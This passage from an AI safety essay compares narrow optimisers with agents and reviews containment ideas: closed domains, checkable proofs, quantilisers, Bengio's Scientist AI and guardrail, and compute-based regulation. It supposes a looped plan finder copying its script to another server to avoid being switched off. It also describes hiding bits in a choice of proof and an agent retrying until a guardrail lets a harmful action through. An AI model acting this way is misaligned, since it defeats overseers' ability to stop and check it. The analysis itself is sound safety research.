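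These figures illustrate Amdahl's law. If one person had needed ten seconds to approve each message, the approvals alone would have taken 7,500 hours. But people kept control of the larger decisions. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always flow smoothly and others to look for a counterexample. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. This is close to Drexler's division between fast tactical decisions and slower strategic ones.

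The agents worked on a hard intellectual problem by choosing what to compute, what to read and whom to ask. Their task didn't require them to change anything outside the computers they ran on, and OpenAI says it kept them monitored and isolated. This supports the argument that systems find better answers when they can direct their own work, but it gives much less support to the idea that they must also be able to act freely in the world.

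It was not a controlled comparison either. Nobody gave the same model and computing budget to a system that could only think and print an answer, so we can't tell how much the agents' freedom contributed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company's executives put the computing cost in the millions of dollars. The result does show that a general model reached this proof before any narrow theorem prover did. Yudkowsky had this kind of evidence in mind when he said that much of the worry was about what happens first.

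### Where a specialised program still leads

In chess, general models have done much worse than specialised programs. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 language models and found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. One of these, a version of OpenAI's o3 with little time to reason, was rated 758 against chess engines. Epoch AI (2025) gave leading models positions with a single best move, as determined by Stockfish, and in December 2025 the best model found fewer than 40% of these moves. General models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are probably out of date.

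A newer system combines the two kinds of program. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, in which a small language model reads the internal activity of a network from Leela Chess Zero and writes out a move with reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports three ratings from the researchers' paper:

| System | Rating |
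|---|---|
| The chess network alone | 2987 |
| Queen, the language model with the chess network | 2697 |
| The language model without the chess network | 514 |

With a 290-point advantage, the chess network alone would be expected to take about 84% of the points in a match against Queen. Adding the general language model therefore weakened play, though it also provided explanations, which the chess network cannot give. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. These results show that Queen's strength comes from the chess network, but because the language model is so small, they are little evidence of how well the largest models play.

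Chess suits specialised programs unusually well, because its rules never change and an engine can examine millions of positions with little computation. The ratings don't show whether specialised programs will keep their lead in predicting protein structures or the weather, where the evaluator is much less exact. But they do refute the simplest reading of Gwern's proof, that a system with more options will in practice do at least as well at everything.

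An agent that can run programs can use Stockfish, so it doesn't need to play chess better than Stockfish does. The Navier–Stokes agents likewise called the narrow program that checks proofs in Lean rather than replacing it. Both programs do one job extremely well and don't need to become agents, and builders can make the systems that call them as agent-like as they want.

A delivery firm might make the same arrangement. Customers change their minds, drivers fall ill and vans break down, so the firm may well prefer an agent that deals with these problems to a program that prints a list of stops. The agent would still call a route finder, because the ability to telephone customers doesn't improve a proof that a tour is the shortest. The evidence therefore supports the practical claim as a forecast that people will often prefer agents, but not as a claim that narrow optimisers must become agents.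 This is only partly reassuring for safety, because keeping the route finder narrow does not limit the agent that calls it, which has its own access to the firm's telephone and bank account.

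## Designing optimisers that stay narrow and lack goals

The route finder that a delivery firm's agent calls stays narrow because it searches only over possible orders of stops. Developers can similarly restrict other optimisers to a closed domain, accept only answers that people can check, remove the system's memory and give it no credit for later results, or limit how hard it optimises. Each measure blocks only some of the ways an optimiser might become an agent. Scientist AI, a more ambitious proposal, would have a broad model of the world but no goals.

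### Closing the domain

A domain is closed if neither the candidates nor the evaluator involves anything outside it. A closed domain blocks the route to agency that Bostrom described, because buying more computers is not one of the candidates.

Keeping an optimiser narrow depends as much on the evaluator as on the search space. The search that produced radio receivers instead of oscillators had a narrow set of candidates, but it scored them by measuring physical circuits. Scoring them in a simulation without radio waves would have prevented this result, although the search might then have exploited errors in the simulation.

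Closing the domain of a trained network is harder, because its list of permitted outputs doesn't show what it has learned about. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network on limited data for one task, or distilling it from a general model, which means training it to reproduce the general model's answers on one subject. The distilled network might inherit some of the general model's skill with unfamiliar cases while containing knowledge of only the relevant science. Developers could also limit a network's actions to its own field, such as steering a car or running a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents could still collude.

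We cannot close the plan finder's domain without giving up much of its usefulness, since profit depends on nearly everything a company does. Removing messages to officials from its candidate plans would not stop it from influencing an inspector, because it might still give a high score to a plan to buy supplies from the inspector's brother.

### Answers that people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many divisions, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a mathematical proof can be hard to find, but if it is written in Lean, a program can check every step, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

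This measure therefore works even if the system producing the answers is an agent. An agent with an interest in deceiving people could not get a false theorem past a correct checker. However, the check does not cover whether people stated the theorem they meant to, or what they will do with the result.

An agent might also influence people through its choice among correct answers. If a theorem has 1,024 acceptable proofs, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information that have nothing to do with the theorem. People can close this channel by having the checker report only that a proof exists, but then they can't learn anything from reading the proof.

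Anyone can check the length of the route finder's tour by adding up the travel times, but confirming that no tour is shorter also requires checking the lower bounds. Nobody can verify the plan finder's predicted profit without carrying out the plan, and a second model's check of the prediction is only as reliable as that model. Restricting a system to checkable answers therefore suits mathematics and some kinds of programming much better than business strategy.

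### No memory and no credit for later results

A system that keeps no state gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of earlier questions. It cannot spread a plan over several questions unless they carry the necessary information. If its evaluator also counts only immediate results, the system gets no credit for accepting a worse result now to gain a stronger position later. As the theorem about immediate goals showed, it may not need estimates of how likely its actions are to succeed.

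Short horizons block schemes that take a long time to return a profit, whether good or bad, but they don't block harmful actions that are profitable immediately. Suppose the plan finder counts only this month's profit. It will reject a plan to spend £1 million on lobbying against the inspector's department, even if this would be worth £5 million next year, and it will also reject £1 million of staff training with the same return. But the short horizon would not rule out selling customers' private data if that would bring in £2 million this month.

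A program with no internal state may also regain memory by reading files that contain the results of its earlier answers or notes that it wrote. Whether a system is stateless therefore depends on everything people connect to it as well as on the program. Bengio and colleagues consider a subtler case, in which a hidden agent works out its situation from the wording of a question. They propose that the question should not mention the AI or, if it must, should stipulate that the AI has no connection to the world.

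### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed limiting optimisation itself. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary candidates, such as plans a company's managers might write. It scores these candidates, keeps a fixed share from the top, and picks one of those at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. The first 999 are harmless, and their predicted profits rise in equal steps from £0.01 million to £9.99 million. The last would poison a river and has a predicted profit of £50 million.

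| Choose at random from | Number of plans | Chance of the harmful plan | Average predicted profit of the harmless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best plan only | 1 | 100% | – |
| The top 1% | 10 | 10% | £9.95 million |
| The top 10% | 100 | 1% | £9.50 million |
| The top 50% | 500 | 0.2% | £7.50 million |
| All plans | 1,000 | 0.1% | £5.00 million |

A program that maximises profit always picks the poisoning plan. Choosing at random from the top tenth of plans reduces the risk to 1%, and the harmless plans in that tenth are nearly as profitable as the best one. Nobody has to know in advance which plan is harmful. A quantiliser that keeps a share *q* of the candidates makes none of them more than 1/*q* times as likely as it originally was, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of choosing an ordinary plan at random.

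Quantilisation reduces optimisation power, since choosing from the top tenth guarantees only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. This would be useless for the Korean bars, because almost all random tours of 81,998 stops are about equally long, so a tour from the best tenth would hardly be shorter than average. Quantilisation makes sense for open-ended plans, where the highest scores are suspicious, but in a closed domain with an exact evaluator, people may as well use the best answer.

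The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If the company draws a new plan from the top tenth every week, the chance of picking the poisoning plan at least once in a year is about 41%, compared with 5% if it drew from all the plans. The guarantee also depends on the starting distribution. If one manager in a thousand would suggest buying software that maximises profit without supervision, a quantiliser can pick that plan, and the company could end up with an agent.

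### Scientist AI

These measures work best on problems that people can state exactly. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025, a system designed to answer questions about almost anything. Its world model produces causal theories that explain a body of data. Its inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right.

The system should average the predictions of different theories, weighting each theory by how well it explains the data and how short it is. Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well and are equally short. One predicts that the drug will harm 40% of patients with weak hearts, and the other predicts no harm. The system should report a risk of 20%. Ordinary training could produce a network that relies only on the second theory and reports no risk.

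Language models learn to imitate text, much of it written by people with goals. Scientist AI would instead treat each text as an event to explain. If a blogger writes that a share price will double, the observed fact is that the blogger wrote this. One possible explanation is that the price will double, and another is that the blogger owns the shares. The system can then estimate how likely the claim is to be true without learning to write like someone who owns the shares.

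Several further choices are meant to prevent goals from emerging. Training adjusts the network to fit fixed data and never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it. The system keeps no memory between questions. Each question should have only one correct probability, given the data and the initial weights of the theories, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.

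Questions with impossible premises break the last rule. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so no answer is more correct than another. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions.

Self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the one about a failing bank, are more troublesome. Publishing a 90% chance of failure might cause enough withdrawals to make that forecast accurate, while publishing a 5% chance might keep customers calm and also prove accurate. Accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish. The proposed solution is to ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast. That question has a single answer, but the answer may stop being true once people read it.

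A hidden agenda could also enter through the theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that ten extra bits reduce its initial weight by a factor of 1,024. But a large dataset contains far more than ten bits of information, so even a slightly better fit to the data would outweigh that penalty. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their other reply, that an agenda would make the theory's predictions worse.

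The design partly answers Gwern's argument that a system has to act to learn. Scientist AI could propose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could carry them out. But a search for informative experiments is a search over actions in the world, and some of the highest-scoring ones might interfere with the source of the data or hurt somebody. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to exclude experiments that involve tampering and have another copy of the system check proposed experiments for harm.

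### A guardrail for agents

Bengio and colleagues also propose checking other systems as one of the main uses of Scientist AI. Serving as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if this probability is too high. For example, an agent forbidden to "harm the public" could not justify polluting a river by choosing an interpretation that allows it.

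The guardrail's errors matter more when an agent can keep trying. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, independently of each other, an agent that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts are another search that can exploit its evaluator, in this case the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and propose letting it reason for longer about suspicious cases. An agent's operators could also stop it after the first few rejections.

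### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about one part of the proposal, the Predictor, which estimates probabilities. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines what to do with those estimates.

The central requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that training must not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. This rules out rewards for good outcomes in the world. It also rules out releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out better, since a version could score better by making the world easier to predict. Later training data can include the results of past forecasts, but only as ordinary observations.

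The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, we sort all possible Predictors into bands by training score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's initial settings are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system.

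Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. A guardrail also withholds any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:98, and their natural logarithm rises by about 0.7. To assist a harmful plan with thirty steps, the Predictor might have to underestimate the danger of every step. If each error had a one-in-ten chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all thirty would be 1 in 10³⁰.

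Errors in trained networks are often not independent, though. KataGo repeatedly loses games because it misses one kind of threat. A Predictor whose model of chemistry has a gap might likewise underestimate all thirty dangers for the same reason. The Predictor would have no goal, but an agent that discovered the gap could exploit it.

They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that would favour harmful versions. The most serious objection is that the Predictor might develop an internal planner anyway, as some game-playing networks have. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards, and consequence invariance would forbid such training if the puzzles were real tasks. Leela's network, which learned to look ahead by imitating searches, is a closer parallel. A Predictor that has to forecast the moves of planners may learn to plan too. But it might use this ability only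 to work out what others will do, so finding such a planner inside it would not show that it had a goal of its own.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either show up in the written explanations that accompany predictions or have to maintain a rare pattern of errors. They concede that some of the network's internal information might never appear in words. They also admit that the data may not be enough to reveal a danger, and then an honest answer would be no protection.

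The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, single honest mistakes, questions designed to trick the Predictor, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built from a Predictor. Excluding trick questions matters for guardrails, because a capable agent might present its actions in whatever way is most likely to gain approval. The argument gives good reason to think a system trained this way is less likely to develop goals than one trained on rewards, but much weaker support for relying on the system to restrain a hostile agent.

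### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAN$300 million (about US$216 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, has donated computing resources.

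LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. It plans to show its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The 2025 plan was to build early guardrails by adapting existing language models, and to train a system from scratch later. The early guardrails would lack some of the intended protection because the models they are built from have already learned by imitating people.

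The published work is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from people's claims, but does not give a complete algorithm for it. The paper also proposes experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero has also reported experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether similar signals might let a model detect that it is in training. These experiments help us understand current models, but they do not test whether Scientist AI would work.

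LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That may be true of the Predictor by itself. But accurate predictions are just as useful to someone with a harmful goal, and LawZero is researching how to build agents on top of the Predictor.

### How a short script turns the plan finder into an agent

An employee with access to the company's accounts could turn the plan finder into part of an agent with a script of four instructions:

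1. Copy the latest prices, accounts and messages into the plan finder's data.
2. Run the plan finder.
3. Carry out the first step of the plan that it prints.
4. Wait an hour and start again.

Bengio and colleagues warn that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, taking that action, and feeding back the results.

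Suppose the first plan begins with an order for steel from the cheapest supplier. The supplier refuses, and the data for the next run includes the refusal, so the next plan begins with a different supplier. Then an inspector delays the delivery, and the following plan begins with a complaint to the inspector's superior. The plan finder keeps no memory between runs, and its code has not changed. But the script and the plan finder together now keep pushing the company towards higher profits despite obstacles, so the combined system passes the causal test and meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning.

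Whether this agent resists being switched off depends on how the plan finder's model treats the steps of a plan. Suppose the managers intend to stop the script on Friday and their emails about this are in the data. The company will make £2 million by then, and would make another £10 million by the end of the year if the script kept running. If the model assumes that somebody will carry out every step of a plan, protecting the script adds nothing to a plan's score. If the model instead predicts which steps will really happen, the plan finder will favour a plan that starts by renting another server for £10,000 and copying the script to it. That plan scores £11.99 million, compared with £2 million for leaving the script alone. The script's author may never have thought about this difference.

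Some of the safeguards do little once the loop is running. Removing the plan finder's memory has no effect, because the data file serves as its memory. Quantilisation becomes riskier because the plan finder chooses plans much more often. If each hourly run has an independent 1% chance of picking a harmful plan, the chance of picking at least one in a week is about 82%. A guardrail that checks each step separately may miss a harmful plan, because buying a chemical, hiring a lorry and renting land beside a river may each look harmless. It would have to examine the whole plan and what the company has already done.

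A closed domain helps more. The same script wrapped around a route finder would keep replanning a van's journey as the traffic changed. The combined system would be an agent in a modest sense, but it could still only choose the order of the van's stops.

If managers approve every plan without reading it, they are carrying out the third instruction by hand, and the company behaves much as it would with the script in their place. A company can test for this by mixing plans with known faults in with the real ones. If the managers approve 95 out of 100 faulty plans, requiring their approval removes very little of the risk.

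### Rules that treat tools and agents differently

If a tool becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a script, its safety depends partly on who is allowed to connect it. Several policy proposals would regulate narrow or passive systems more lightly than general autonomous ones.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes the strictest rules for systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A powerful program that only predicts protein structures is strong in just one of these, so it would face lighter requirements. He would also cap the computation for training any system at 10²⁷ operations.

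Aguirre's criteria match the main worry better than a limit on computation alone, but they are hard to apply. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure generality or goal-directedness, and a regulator would have to decide how much of each counts as strong. The plan finder is arguably strong in intelligence and generality but not in autonomy, and adding the four-line script makes it strong in all three. A company could add the script after the regulator had approved the program.

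MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), restricts AI training mainly by how much computation it uses. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Officials could exempt activities in fields they judged safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

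A limit on computation is much easier to verify than a limit on autonomy, but it also restricts narrow systems. The protein model ESM3 would slightly exceed the limit. Officials might exempt it as medical technology because it could help design drugs, but exempting a whole field would not address any help the model could give to a biological attack. That danger doesn't depend on whether the model is an agent. Better training methods could also eventually produce a capable general agent with less computation than the treaty's limit.

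Both proposals must also account for combinations of systems. The EU assesses the generality of each model separately, but a collection of services like Drexler's may be general and autonomous even if none of its components is. Regulators could instead place duties on whoever connects a system to a bank account, a laboratory or the internet. The owner of a route finder would then have few obligations, while a company that ran the plan finder in a loop would have to show that people could supervise it and switch it off. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against someone who ran the loop in secret, and it would have to define supervision in a way that excludes managers who approve everything.
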